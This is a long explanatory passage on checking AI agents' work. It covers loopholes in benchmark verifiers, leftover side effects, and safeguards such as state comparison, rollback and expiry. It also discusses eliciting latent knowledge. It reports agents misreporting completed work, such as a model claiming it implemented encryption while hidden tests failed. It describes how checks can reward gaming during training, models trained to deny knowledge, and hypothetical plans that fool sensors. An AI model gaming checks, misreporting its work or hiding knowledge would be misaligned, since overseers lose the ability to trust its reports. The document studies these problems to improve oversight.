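Formally verified plans remain a proposal, but AI developers already rely on simple end-state checks in benchmarks. A benchmark for agents is a set of tasks with a simulated workplace and a program that grades the result. A task might be to refund an order or fix a bug. When the agent stops, the program inspects the final database, files or screen and reports a pass or a fail. Benchmark designers often call this program a verifier, although it only tests whether the final state meets a condition and proves nothing about the agent's plan in advance.

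Researchers can measure the errors in these checks because they can restore the same starting state many times, change one action and see what difference it makes. They can also investigate why a bad result passed. As in the database example, the check may have been unable to measure the relevant fact, the world model may not have represented it, or the condition may not have included it.

### The payment request that nobody counted

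A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. Computer scientists call the second requirement a frame condition. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined whether the checks in two well-known benchmarks enforce it.

The method comes from software testing, where engineers deliberately put faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. Abrich took each benchmark's correct solution and made one change by hand. Some edits left out part of the work or changed a requested value, while others added something nobody had asked for. The harness then executed the edited solution using the benchmark's normal actions, and a separate inspection recorded the effect before the benchmark's check graded the run. The inspection was necessary because some edits have no effect; liking the same song twice, for example,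 caused no extra write to the database. A pass counted as an error only if the inspection confirmed the unwanted effect.

In AppWorld, agents control simulated everyday apps by sending them commands. One task is to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. An edited run sent the last one twice. One coworker got an extra request and notification, but the run still passed every test. The tests check that each expected request exists and that no older ones were changed or deleted, but they don't count the new requests. They match requests to coworkers, so two identical requests become a single entry.

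Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks (three variants each of 16 templates), and 39 of the edited runs passed the tests. In 33 of these, the repeat caused no additional write, so they are not confirmed errors. The other six are the three variants of the dinner task and the three of a task that adds songs to a music queue. Repeating the write added data in five templates, and the tests caught it in three.

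The tests could read the duplicate request in the database, so the fault was in the condition they checked. Abrich fixed this by adding one line per template. The new lines required exactly one new request for each coworker who owed money, and the right number of new songs in the queue. With them, all six duplicates failed and all six correct runs still passed.

Such a repair covers only the failure its author has thought of. Abrich also tried the repaired tests on 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of them, the agent had added songs to the queue but had also started playing music without being asked. That run passed the repaired tests too.

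### A warning that disappears before the check

The other benchmark, WorkArena, includes a check for unrequested changes. Its agents fill in forms on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal requests. While an agent works, a script in the web page monitors the fields that the task doesn't mention and sets a warning flag if one of them changes. A run with the flag set gets no reward. But the flag exists only in that page, and submitting the form loads a new page, so the flag is usually gone by the time the check runs.

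Abrich edited runs so that they filled in every requested field correctly but also filled in one extra field, and paired each edited run with a correct one. Of the 84 scheduled pairs, 36 were complete and valid. All 36 edited runs passed when the check ran once after submission. A separate inspection of the saved records found the extra value in every one.

The other 48 pairs are not evidence either way. In 27 of them, WorkArena gave each copy of a hardware task a new serial number, so the two runs were not comparable. In the remaining 21, the extra field was hidden, read-only or disabled. The 36 valid pairs cover only 12 fields on two kinds of form.

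WorkArena's software can also run the check after every step, which may detect the flag before the page disappears. When Abrich ran the check after each field, it caught all 12 extra fields if the run filled them in first. If the run filled them in last, it caught the four drop-down menus but gave full reward to all eight runs where the extra field was a text field or a link to another record. This is probably because a browser reports a change to these fields only when the cursor leaves them. For the last field on the form, that happens with the click on the submit button, just before the new page loads.

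The condition covered unrequested fields in this case, so the gap was in measurement. The evidence usually disappears one step before the check, whereas in the six-state machine from control theory it appeared one step after. A copy of the check that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

### Planted errors and real ones

Both checks did well at confirming the requested work. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field defaulted to the right value. They also rejected all 118 runs that would have been correct for a task that differed in one detail, such as the amount or the recipient.

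Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checks' source code and acknowledges that the contrast partly reflects where he looked, so it doesn't establish that unrequested changes are the main weakness of such checks. The results show that these errors are possible but don't estimate how often they occur. Abrich also has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a company that makes tools for confirming the effects of automated actions, though the code and evidence are public.

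Agents sometimes repeat payment requests in unedited runs. Among AppWorld's published runs from 2024, Abrich found 249 that created a payment request, and 29 sent the same request twice. In six of the 29, the database ended up with two identical requests. An agent may do this because it can't tell whether its first request went through.

Agents do make this mistake, but it never led to an undeserved pass in this sample, because all 29 of those runs failed. Nine failed a test that required exactly one new request, the kind of test the dinner task lacked. The other 20 failed only for other reasons. The published runs come from different tasks than the ones with the loophole, and today's agents are much more capable than those of 2024, so we can't tell from either figure how often an agent would now send a duplicate in the dinner task.

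### Comparing the whole database with a reference

A check can catch unwanted changes without listing each one if it compares the whole end state with the correct one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark that does this for 507 tasks. Each task comes with a reference copy of the correct final database. The agents work for a simulated retailer, hotel-booking company and car insurer, and for the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy.

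When the agent stops, the check compares hashes of the two databases. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the data, and in practice it changes if the data differs at all. The check then lists the fields that differ. An agent can look things up in any order, recover from mistakes and ask the customer questions, and it still passes if the final database matches the reference. A duplicate support ticket or an unnecessary access right makes the run fail, even if nobody thought to forbid it. This method would also have caught the fourth payment request in the dinner task without a rule about counting.

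Li, Ko and colleagues analysed 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 43 per cent of the failures, or about 28 per cent of all attempts, the agent left something extra and unintended in the database. Nobody had edited these runs, so the agents made these mistakes themselves.

Most of the failures would have looked finished to someone who saw only the agent's messages and commands. In 81 per cent of them, the agent ended the conversation properly after making at least one change to the database. In 67 per cent, the last response from its tools also contained no error message.

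These numbers don't show how many failures a selective check like AppWorld's would have passed, because many attempts had more than one fault. The database had a wrong value in 78 per cent of failures, lacked an expected change in 25 per cent and had something extra in 43 per cent, which adds up to well over 100 per cent. A selective check might have rejected an attempt for a wrong refund without detecting the duplicate ticket. The study measures how much agents leave behind that a check can catch only if one of its conditions mentions it. Comparing the whole database catches any such change within it.

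The method needs a single correct answer, so Li, Ko and colleagues excluded tasks that people could reasonably resolve in several ways. Real jobs are often like this. The databases are also small enough, at 638 rows across all five businesses, that the designers could prepare and inspect a complete reference for every task. The company in the migration example couldn't do this for everything on both of its servers.

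The check can still miss anything outside the database. For 477 of the 507 tasks, it doesn't cover what the agent finally tells the customer. An agent would pass if it cancelled a hotel booking as requested and then told the customer that the room was still reserved. The customer's false belief would be latent state, like the rival's expectations in the medical pump example, and it would matter when the customer arrived at the hotel.

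### Judging an agent from its screen

Researchers usually can't read the database behind a real website, so they grade an agent that shops or books flights online from screenshots and a log of its actions. They often leave the judgement to a language model. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one such system, the Universal Verifier, and describe it in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*.

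Before it sees what the agent did, the system writes a list of criteria based on the task. It then scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. Earlier systems gave the model a large batch of screenshots at once or only the last few, which made a brief but important change easier to miss.

Criteria written in advance can't cover every way an agent might exceed its task. The criteria for buying a camera, for example, are unlikely to include a rule against also buying a warranty. The Universal Verifier therefore checks the run again for unrequested actions that have material consequences and haven't already been penalised under the criteria. Such an action almost always makes the outcome a failure, even if the agent did everything it was asked.

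Rosset and colleagues compared the system with two earlier ones on 140 runs that their own experts labelled and 106 that outside annotators labelled. In this table, "false pass" means the share of runs people judged failures that a system passed, and "false fail" means the share of runs people judged successes that it failed. Each cell gives the result for the 140 runs, then for the 106.

| System | Language model | False passes | False fails |
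|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, but it rejects almost a third of successful ones. For a safety check, wrongly rejecting a run is better than wrongly passing one. The verifier's accuracy was 81 per cent measured against the experts' labels and 88 per cent against the outside annotators'. Giving GPT-5.2 to the older systems reduced their false passes but made them reject more successful runs, so the newer language model doesn't account for all of the Universal Verifier's improvement over them.

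People are also an imperfect standard. The Universal Verifier's agreement with the outside annotators was 0.58, while the annotators' agreement with one another ranged from 0.53 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed about 17 per cent of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Many had probably overlooked a real mistake, although some may have deferred to a confident explanation.

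These figures cover the whole task, so they don't show how many unrequested side effects the extra pass catches. Language models seem to be bad at identifying such effects. Abrich cites a test by Lù and colleagues in which the best model at spotting bad side effects named the mistake correctly in only 24 per cent of 232 runs.

Two of the gaps affect a system like this: the criteria may not mention a side effect, and the system may not measure it. The extra pass makes up for the first gap but not the second. If the camera shop signs the customer up for a subscription on a page the agent never opens, no screenshot will show it. The error rates combine mistakes from both gaps with plain misjudgements, so they don't measure either gap separately.

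### What leftover work does to the next agent

The studies so far only grade the run itself. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when another agent continues from the state a run leaves behind.

They collected 198 such states from programming and system-administration tasks. In each case, an AI agent had declared its work complete, but the work failed tests that the agent couldn't see. Most of the states are codebases that contain the agent's changes. The other 33 are whole machines, which can include installed software and running programs. The researchers saved these machines with their programs still running so that each new run could start from the same state.

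A second agent then received the original request and the leftover state. Nobody told it about the earlier attempt, though it could inspect everything the first agent had left. The researchers also gave the same tasks to the same agents from a clean start. Success rates were as follows:

| Agent | Code, clean start | Code, leftover state | Machine, clean start | Machine, leftover state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
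| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Every agent did much worse with the leftover work than without it. This is surprising because half of the leftover code states already passed at least 98.4 per cent of the hidden tests.

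The agents were capable of fixing what was wrong. They passed between 73 and 88 per cent of the tests that the inherited code failed when they started from scratch, but only 14 to 48 per cent when they started from that code. Li, Liu and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias, because the agents let the earlier work define what remained to be done instead of comparing that work with the request. Any of the agents could have discarded the inherited code and started again, but none did. In the runs that failed, they kept between 86 and 99 per cent of the first agent's lines.

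In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash reviewed the inherited changes to a program that needed an encryption feature. It ran the program's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. In its closing message, it claimed to have implemented the feature, but eleven hidden tests still failed. The same model had passed all eleven from a clean start.

SWE-Residual measures part of the continuation. It doesn't directly measure any of the three gaps, since every leftover state failed the hidden tests. In the encryption case, though, someone who used the program's own tests as the end-state check would have passed a state with the feature unfinished, because those tests didn't cover the missing part.

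These agents usually didn't notice and repair what an earlier check had missed, even when the fault was in files they had opened. This is a warning for Dalrymple's chain of short deployments, in which each period starts where the last one ended. A developer might get better results by telling the second agent to distrust the existing work, but an operator who believes that the last period ended well has no reason to give that instruction.

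### When the check also trains the agent

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers often take the score from the same kind of check that grades a benchmark. Abrich identifies three published training methods that use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks, including the three versions of the dinner task. All three methods calculate the reward from the test results alone, so a run that sends a duplicate request earns the same maximum reward as a correct one.

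One common training method has the model attempt a task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose eight attempts at the dinner task produce four fails, three clean passes and one pass with a duplicate request. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average is 0.5. All four passes score above average, so training makes the attempt with the duplicate request more likely, along with the three clean ones.

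This gives duplicates no advantage over clean passes. But if the app sometimes loses a request, an agent that sends everything once might pass 50 per cent of the time, and one that sends everything twice might pass 60 per cent of the time. Training will then favour sending twice, because it gets more reward on average. As in a search over plans, an unsound check does most damage when what it misses also helps the agent to pass.

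An error in a benchmark gives one model the wrong score, which researchers can correct by regrading the saved runs. If the error is in a check used for training, correcting it afterwards doesn't remove the habit the model learned, and the model will carry that habit to other tasks and companies. Checks that make the same mistake every time are a particular concern. In work reviewed by Abrich, Rad and colleagues found that random errors needn't stop a simple learner from finding the right behaviour, as long as good attempts pass more often than bad ones. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors can make training stall or collapse. The dinner task's tests are systematically wrong because they overlook the duplicate in every variant. Abrich didn't train a model, however, so nobody yet knows whether a model would learn to exploit this loophole during training.

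A broader check can give a better training reward. Li, Ko and colleagues trained a Qwen model on separate tasks using Thinkingbox's verdicts, and its success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent. Under that reward, the model scores zero for any attempt that leaves an extra record behind. But in most of the benchmark's tasks, the verdict does not depend on the agent's closing message, and training on such verdicts does not reward the model for reporting truthfully what it has done.

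### How far the results apply

The four studies use small, closed environments whose designers decide what exists in them. In AppWorld and Thinkingbox, the database is almost the entire world, so researchers can find out exactly what an agent changed. For the same reason, none of the studies measures what happens when the world model leaves out something real. For example, they don't simulate a coworker paying for dinner twice because of a duplicate request. In the 2026 incidents, agents reached other organisations' systems, for which nobody had a complete reference state.

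The side effects are also mostly minor, such as a repeated song or an extra entry on a form. Their frequency is little evidence of how often agents would leave a sub-agent running or sign a two-year lease, especially as agents can't do either in many benchmarks. None of the studies measures harm after the run. SWE-Residual comes closest by measuring whether the next agent finishes a task, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is worse off.

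No agent in these studies worked from a plan that anyone had formally proved safe. A proof would have prevented some of the ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong values that Thinkingbox found in most failed attempts. It wouldn't have helped with the dinner, because the plan that sends four requests passes AppWorld's tests.

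## How can a checker find or account for more of what a plan leaves behind?

Abrich repaired the dinner task's tests with one extra line, but only after finding the duplicate request. A company that lets an AI work on its database overnight also needs protection from leftovers that nobody has thought of. It can compare everything on its systems before and after the AI's work, record whatever the AI creates, set expiry dates, restore the whole environment, wait and check again, or ask the AI what it left. Expiry dates and a full restore can remove leftovers even if nobody finds them.

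### Comparing everything before and after

Before the AI starts, the engineer lists every process, schedule, account, file and rented machine. At six, the engineer makes the same lists again and looks for an explanation for each difference. The company's request explains the new tables, but nobody asked for the copying program. The engineer can find the program this way without suspecting it in advance, as long as the lists include the old server's processes.

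The lists cover only the places and kinds of things the engineer includes. A list of the company's own machines won't show a lease held by the hosting provider. Staff and automatic updates also change busy systems. If they make 400 changes that night, the engineer has to pick out the few the AI made, which is much easier if the system records who made each change.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, automate this comparison with a system called EffectMatch. Before an agent acts, the application that gave it the task specifies which lasting changes it approves, such as invoice 4711 going from "pending" to "paid". The agent's command then runs in a database transaction that EffectMatch holds open while it lists every change, so none is permanent yet. If the database has automatically added an unapproved notification, for example, the lists differ and EffectMatch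 cancels the whole transaction.

The verdict is "exact" if the lists match, "diverged" if they differ, and "indeterminate" if EffectMatch can't establish that it detected every change. Later work goes ahead only after an exact match. For database jobs, EffectMatch also examines the ways a command could make a lasting change, and doesn't start the job if it can neither observe nor block one of them. A migration job with permission to start programs on the server would probably fail this test, so the copying program would never run.

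Zhang and colleagues tried EffectMatch on twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, with approved results worked out in advance. They planted faults such as a missing change or a wrong value. EffectMatch accepted all 36 clean runs and rejected all 117 with a wrong result. A more conventional safeguard, which discards the work when a tool reports an error, accepted all 117. EffectMatch also made no mistakes on a larger set of 206 tasks, but the approved results there came from saved correct runs. The larger test therefore shows that the comparison works once someone has the approved result, but it doesn't show that approved results are easy to write.

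Another of their experiments shows why it helps to compare results instead of reviewing requests. It used 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, but one in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given only the information available in advance, approved 8 pairs and held back 30, so it let 8 hidden effects through and blocked 30 harmless actions. Any reviewer with the same information has to treat both actions in a pair alike. Comparing the results afterwards gave the right answer for every action.

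The faults in these experiments were artificial, and people still had to decide which tables and routes EffectMatch should cover. With many outside services, EffectMatch can't inspect a change before it takes effect, so it can only read the result afterwards and stop later steps if something is wrong. In a test on GitHub, the changes that had already reached the site stayed there.

### A second inspector that ignores the agent's account

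Writing down the approved result in advance isn't always practical. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, describe a system for operating desktop software that checks work using only the original instruction. When the main agent declares a task finished, a separate AI called the finish gate examines the saved files and application data. It sees none of the main agent's messages or plans, so a confident but mistaken account can't mislead it. In one case it found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar, although a complete copy was in the downloads folder. If the gate rejects the work, the main agent can try again, up to three times.

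StateAct succeeded on 26.9 per cent of a benchmark's 108 long tasks with the gate and 23.1 per cent without it. But 76 tasks reached the gate with errors, and it passed 68 of them. Yang and colleagues judged that a check of this kind could have caught 14 of the 68. Most of the others contained wrong values or came from errors of reasoning. A gate that reads the same sources as the agent and interprets them in the same way will tend to reach the same wrong answer.

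The gate also checks mainly for the requested result. It would catch missing customer records, but it is less likely to catch a program that nobody requested. To find leftovers, a checker would need instructions to look for additions and access to the places where they might be.

### Recording each creation until someone closes it

A checker can work from a record of what the AI created instead of from what is now on the machines. The company allows the AI to start programs, open accounts, rent servers and place orders only through a service that records each one. Each entry gives the item's location, its cost and how to close it. When the AI finishes, either the item's host must confirm that the item no longer exists, or a named person must agree to take it over. The job fails the check while any entry remains open.

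This can reveal leftovers that aren't on any of the company's machines. The server lease has an entry because the AI ordered it through the service, and somebody has to accept responsibility for the £21,600 before the job passes. Allowing handovers also makes the rule practical, because the company will want to keep some things. The backup of the customer records, for example, is useful for a few weeks, provided somebody knows to delete it later.

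The record fails if the AI can bypass the service, and it covers what a sub-agent creates only if the sub-agent must use the service too. It also wouldn't show changes in a rival's expectations.

A checker should count a missing record against a job. In one test of EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues stopped 90 runs after they had saved a correct result but before they had recorded the outcome. EffectMatch let no dependent work begin in any of them. Somebody would then have to sort out 90 jobs that had gone well, but treating missing records as successes would also let through jobs that had gone badly.

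### Giving leftovers an expiry date

A time limit can end something a plan left behind, even if nobody has found it. Dalrymple's shutdown timer limits only the AI, but a company can also put a timer on every program the AI starts and every credential it receives. The operating system enforces the limit on programs, the issuing service enforces it on credentials, and only a person can extend either. If the copying program had to stop at half past six, it would no longer be running when the clerk started work.

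A budget can act as a timer too. If the AI rents a server at £3 an hour from a prepaid account with £60 in it, and the provider stops service when the money runs out, the server lasts 20 hours. If the AI pays with the company's credit card, the server could run for months.

Expiry doesn't prevent harm before the deadline, and a short-lived item can create a permanent one. For example, an AI can use a one-hour key to open an account that never closes. To prevent this, anything the AI creates with a key should expire no later than the key does. That rule is easy to enforce inside one service but much harder across several companies, because the hosting provider won't shorten a 24-month lease when the AI's password expires.

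Some things are dangerous to shut down or delete automatically. A timer might delete a backup the morning the company needs it, so the engineer has to decide which items should expire automatically and which need to be handed over to someone.

### Throwing away or restoring the environment

The company can also delete the whole environment where leftovers might be. It can run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, then copy out the finished tables and delete everything else. In the migration, it could wipe the old server once the new database was ready. That would remove the copying program and any scheduled jobs there, even if no one knew they existed. But if the company keeps a copy of the whole database instead of just the customer tables, it may also keep the AI's extra account.

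A restore is harder to get right when the AI has also changed an outside service. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user restores only the local files, the report disappears but the corrections remain. Several existing sandbox tools have this limitation.

The Planarian system saves "statepoints", which cover local files, running programs and supported changes to remote services. For local state, it stores a copy that it can return to. For a remote database, it keeps instructions for undoing each change. Before a command alters any rows, Planarian saves their old values, and afterwards it records which rows the command affected. To go back, it undoes the changes in reverse order. It refuses to run any request that it has no way to undo.

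Saving and restoring state in this way added about 1 per cent to the time for nine system-administration tasks and 3 per cent for 50 database tasks. Making complete copies instead added 20 per cent on the same system-administration tasks. The experiments measured speed and task performance, not how often something survives a restore.

The Planarian prototype can undo only database changes. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the data that the AI can see or alter. Suppose the AI edits a customer's record at 3 a.m., the clerk corrects the address at 9, and the company undoes the AI's work at 10. Planarian would restore the values from before 3 a.m. and erase the clerk's correction, which is the same harm the copying program did.

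Some effects can't be fully undone. A company can send a second message withdrawing the first, but it can't make the recipient forget what they read. It can ask for its money back, but the payee may refuse. Planarian's refusal to send requests it can't undo is therefore an important safeguard, provided the agent has no other way to reach the outside service. The agent might have one if it can run commands in a sandbox with open internet access.

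### Waiting and checking again

Some leftovers become visible if the company waits before relying on the result. The engineer checks the databases at six, leaves everything running and repeats the check after a set period. How long to wait depends on things the engineer may not know.

Suppose a hidden quantity starts at 1, grows by half each day and becomes visible when it reaches 50. After seven days it is 1.5⁷, or about 17, so a check after a week misses it. It is 38.4 on day nine and 57.7 on day ten, when a check finds it. If the quantity starts at h₀, multiplies by g each day and becomes visible at V, the time it takes is

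t = ln(V/h₀) / ln(g)

The formula gives 9.6 days here, so daily checks find the quantity on day ten. If it grew by 10 per cent a day instead of 50, they would find it on day 42. If it grew by 50 per cent a day but started at 0.01, they would find it on day 22. To choose a safe wait from the formula, the engineer needs a lower limit on both the quantity's starting size and its growth rate.

Finding the quantity on day ten may also be too late. With the harm bound of 10 from the earlier example, it exceeds the bound on day six. If the quantity became visible at 5, the engineer would find it on day four and have two days to act. Waiting protects people only if the evidence appears before serious harm does, or if the system stays isolated in the meantime.

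Some leftovers respond to events, so waiting longer may not reveal them. The copying program has no visible effect until somebody edits the new database. The engineer could trigger the program by changing a test customer's address at five past six and looking again two minutes later, which would be a much better test than leaving the database untouched for a week. But this works only if the engineer thinks to try an edit, and few people would think to create a second folder called "staging" to see whether a nightly job emptied it.

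### Asking the AI what it left

The AI that made the plan may have the best information about its effects. With present agents, asking the AI takes little effort and is sometimes enough. If the agent started a copying program, the command is in its transcript, and a truthful answer would lead the engineer to it. A "no" is less useful. Suppose 10 per cent of plans leave something harmful and the AI admits this in 80 per cent of those cases, with no false alarms. After a "no", the chance of a harmful leftover is still about 2 per cent. If the AI never admits the leftovers that an engineer couldn't find, asking doesn't help with those.

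Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how people could train a model to report what it knows when they can't check the answer, a problem usually called ELK. In their example, an AI controls the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, and people watch the room through a camera. A predictor inside the AI works out what the camera would show after any series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose video looks good to them.

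The search may find a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal, or one in which a thief takes the diamond and something makes the camera show it still there. Both videos look the same. To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way, because the picture no longer depends on what is in the room. The model therefore contains information that people need but can't get from its output.

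More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor. They consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it, and would prefer to ask whether the diamond is really there.

Engineers could add a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions, and train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator would use this to say whether the diamond is in the vault. A human simulator instead gives the answer a person would reach from watching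 the video.

The translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, so the training score can't distinguish them. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, the simulator even scores better, because it repeats those mistakes. The two differ only when people can't tell what happened. For example, if a thief has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it in place, the translator says the diamond isn't safe and the simulator says it is. In the database example, a human simulator would report that nothing was left running whenever the engineer would have believed that.

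### How far research on ELK has come

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, also offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its researchers could at the time describe a case in which each training method they had considered would fail.

One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a human simulator would ignore much of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick an answer that fits what a person can see. Its answers would change with the internal state but be no more honest.

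Later experiments look for knowledge inside real language models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose in which simple probes recovered correct answers from models' internal activity even when the models gave wrong ones. Its own method trains a second persona within the model that can draw directly on the model's internal state. *MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of locating and testing hidden knowledge, and reports finding it in 78.3 per cent of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

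In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model adapted its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. They then measured how well different techniques helped another AI guess the secret. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and had the model continue it, which requires no access to the model's internals.

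These results are encouraging for ordinary audits because they show that auditors can sometimes uncover what a model denies. But the researchers knew the secrets in advance, so they could tell whether a technique had worked, which a company asking about an unknown leftover can't do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to address this by training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model correctly extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training, which is close to the original problem.

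### All six measures on the database job

Suppose the AI leaves behind the copying program on the old server, a password for an extra account on the new database, a server rented by the hour from another company, and the signed 24-month lease. The table shows what each measure would do.

| Leftover | Compare inventories | Record creations | Set expiry dates | Discard or restore | Wait and recheck | Ask the AI |
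|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying program | Finds it if the lists cover the old server | Finds it if the AI used the recording service | Stops it at the deadline | Removes it if the company wipes the old server | Finds it after an edit to the new database | Finds it if the answer is honest |
| Password | Finds the account, but not copies of the password | Finds the account, but perhaps not copies | Makes every copy useless | Works only if the account goes too | Misses it until somebody uses it | May also reveal copies |
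| Rented server | Finds it only with the provider's records | Finds it if the AI used the recording service | Ends it when the budget runs out | Leaves it running | Finds it when a bill arrives | Finds it if the answer is honest |
| Signed contract | Finds it only with the provider's records | Finds it, but can't cancel it | Has no effect on the term | Has no effect on the debt | Finds it at the first invoice | Finds it, but can't cancel it |

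The company would do better to require a person's approval before the AI signs the contract, because it would still have to pay £21,600 if the check found the contract at six.

Using several measures together helps most when they fail for different reasons. Inventories that miss 20 per cent of leftovers and a record of creations that misses 10 per cent would together miss only 2 per cent if their failures were independent. But both may fail when the AI works through an outside company. If the inventories also miss everything the record misses, the two together miss 10 per cent. A search over plans can make this worse by favouring plans that put leftovers where both measures miss them.

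### Does guaranteed safe AI need ELK?

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a short summary of the research area, calls the approach "notable for not requiring that we solve ELK". It adds that the approach does require solving ontology, which here means describing the world in terms that match what people care about.

The claim is reasonable because a verifier doesn't have to trust the AI that made the plan or query its knowledge. With a suitable world model and specification, the verifier can reject the copying program regardless of how the AI describes it. For a small system with a short list of commands, this may be all the company needs.

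The claim depends on Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that the world model include every future effect relevant to the specification. Suppose the planner has learned from old logs that the hosting provider restarts stopped programs after maintenance, but the world model doesn't include this. The verifier proves that the copying program will be gone by 6:00, and the provider starts it again at 5:55. An honest answer from the planner would have exposed the omission. The proof avoids the need for ELK only if people can get such facts into the model some other way.

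People also can't solve the ontology problem separately from ELK. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification. If engineers write the world model by hand, they know what its variables mean. If an AI learns the model from data, they need to find out which of its variables, if any, stands for "a program is still running". A verifier can prove that a variable stays at zero, but if people have misunderstood the variable, the proof won't protect the clerk's correction. So the claim is right about honest answers from the planner, but when the world model is learned, much of the difficulty moves to interpreting that model.

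In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposes an approach that requires less than a full solution. He describes a predictor that classifies statements as true, false or unknown. It might answer "unknown" even when it has the information to answer, but he argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers. For uncertain events, they would ask about a probability, such as whether the chance of harm is below 1 per cent. If the predictor couldn't confirm this, they wouldn't carry out the plan.

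Like EffectMatch's indeterminate verdict, this approach leaves some good plans unapproved to avoid approving bad ones. It is practical only if the predictor can produce high-confidence answers about enough useful plans. Its guarantee holds in the limit of more data and computing power, so it doesn't establish how far to trust a particular predictor today. Bengio's predictor expresses hidden facts in ordinary language, and he acknowledges that he can't completely rule out the words' meanings drifting during training. If "still running" came to mean "visible on the engineer's screen", the predictor could report with high confidence that nothing was still running while the copying program kept replacing records.

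## Can a guarantee cover state that nobody observes?

A company doesn't need to know which hidden state its servers are in if every state they could be in is safe. It also doesn't need a full list of what an AI left behind if the AI can have changed the world only a little. In principle, either guarantee could protect against a leftover that never expires and that the company has missed in every inventory.

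### Planning for every state the readings allow

Suppose the check at the horizon gives the reading y. The states consistent with y are those that the plan can reach and that produce this reading:

K(y) = {s ∈ R : O(s) = y}

If every state in K(y) is also in S, the set of states that are safe to leave alone, the company can rely on the result without knowing the actual state. A check is sound exactly when K(y) lies entirely within S for every reading y that passes.

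Suppose the company's model contains two facts that the tables don't show. The copying program may be running or stopped, and the old server's connection to the new database may be open or closed. The program can overwrite the clerk's correction only if it is running and the connection is open. The tables match in all four cases:

| Copying program | Connection | Safe to leave alone? | State if the AI closes the connection |
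|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Open | No | Running, closed: safe |
| Running | Closed | Yes | No change |
| Stopped | Open | Yes | Stopped, closed: safe |
| Stopped | Closed | Yes | No change |

A verifier that requires safety in every consistent state rejects the plan because one of the four states is harmful. It does so even if that state's probability is only one in a million.

The AI can repair the plan by closing the connection as its last step. This turns the harmful state into a safe one, so the verifier accepts the plan even though nobody learns whether the program was running.

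A measurement can also show that the plan is safe, but only if it rules out every unsafe state. Suppose the engineer can read the status of the connection but can't list the programs on the old server. If the connection is closed, the two remaining states are both safe and the engineer can sign off. If it is open, the program may still be running and the plan stays rejected. If the company needs the connection for something else, the engineer could leave it open and ask for access to the list of programs instead.

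A real verifier is limited to the states in its model. Over-approximation keeps the proof valid but makes the verifier reject some good plans, and it can't help if the model has no variable for programs.

The company can sometimes cover an unknown cause by including its effects in the model. For example, the model could allow any record in the new database to change at any moment. A proof that held under this assumption would cover the copying program, the scheduled job and the outside service without naming any of them.

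### People as sets of possible behaviours

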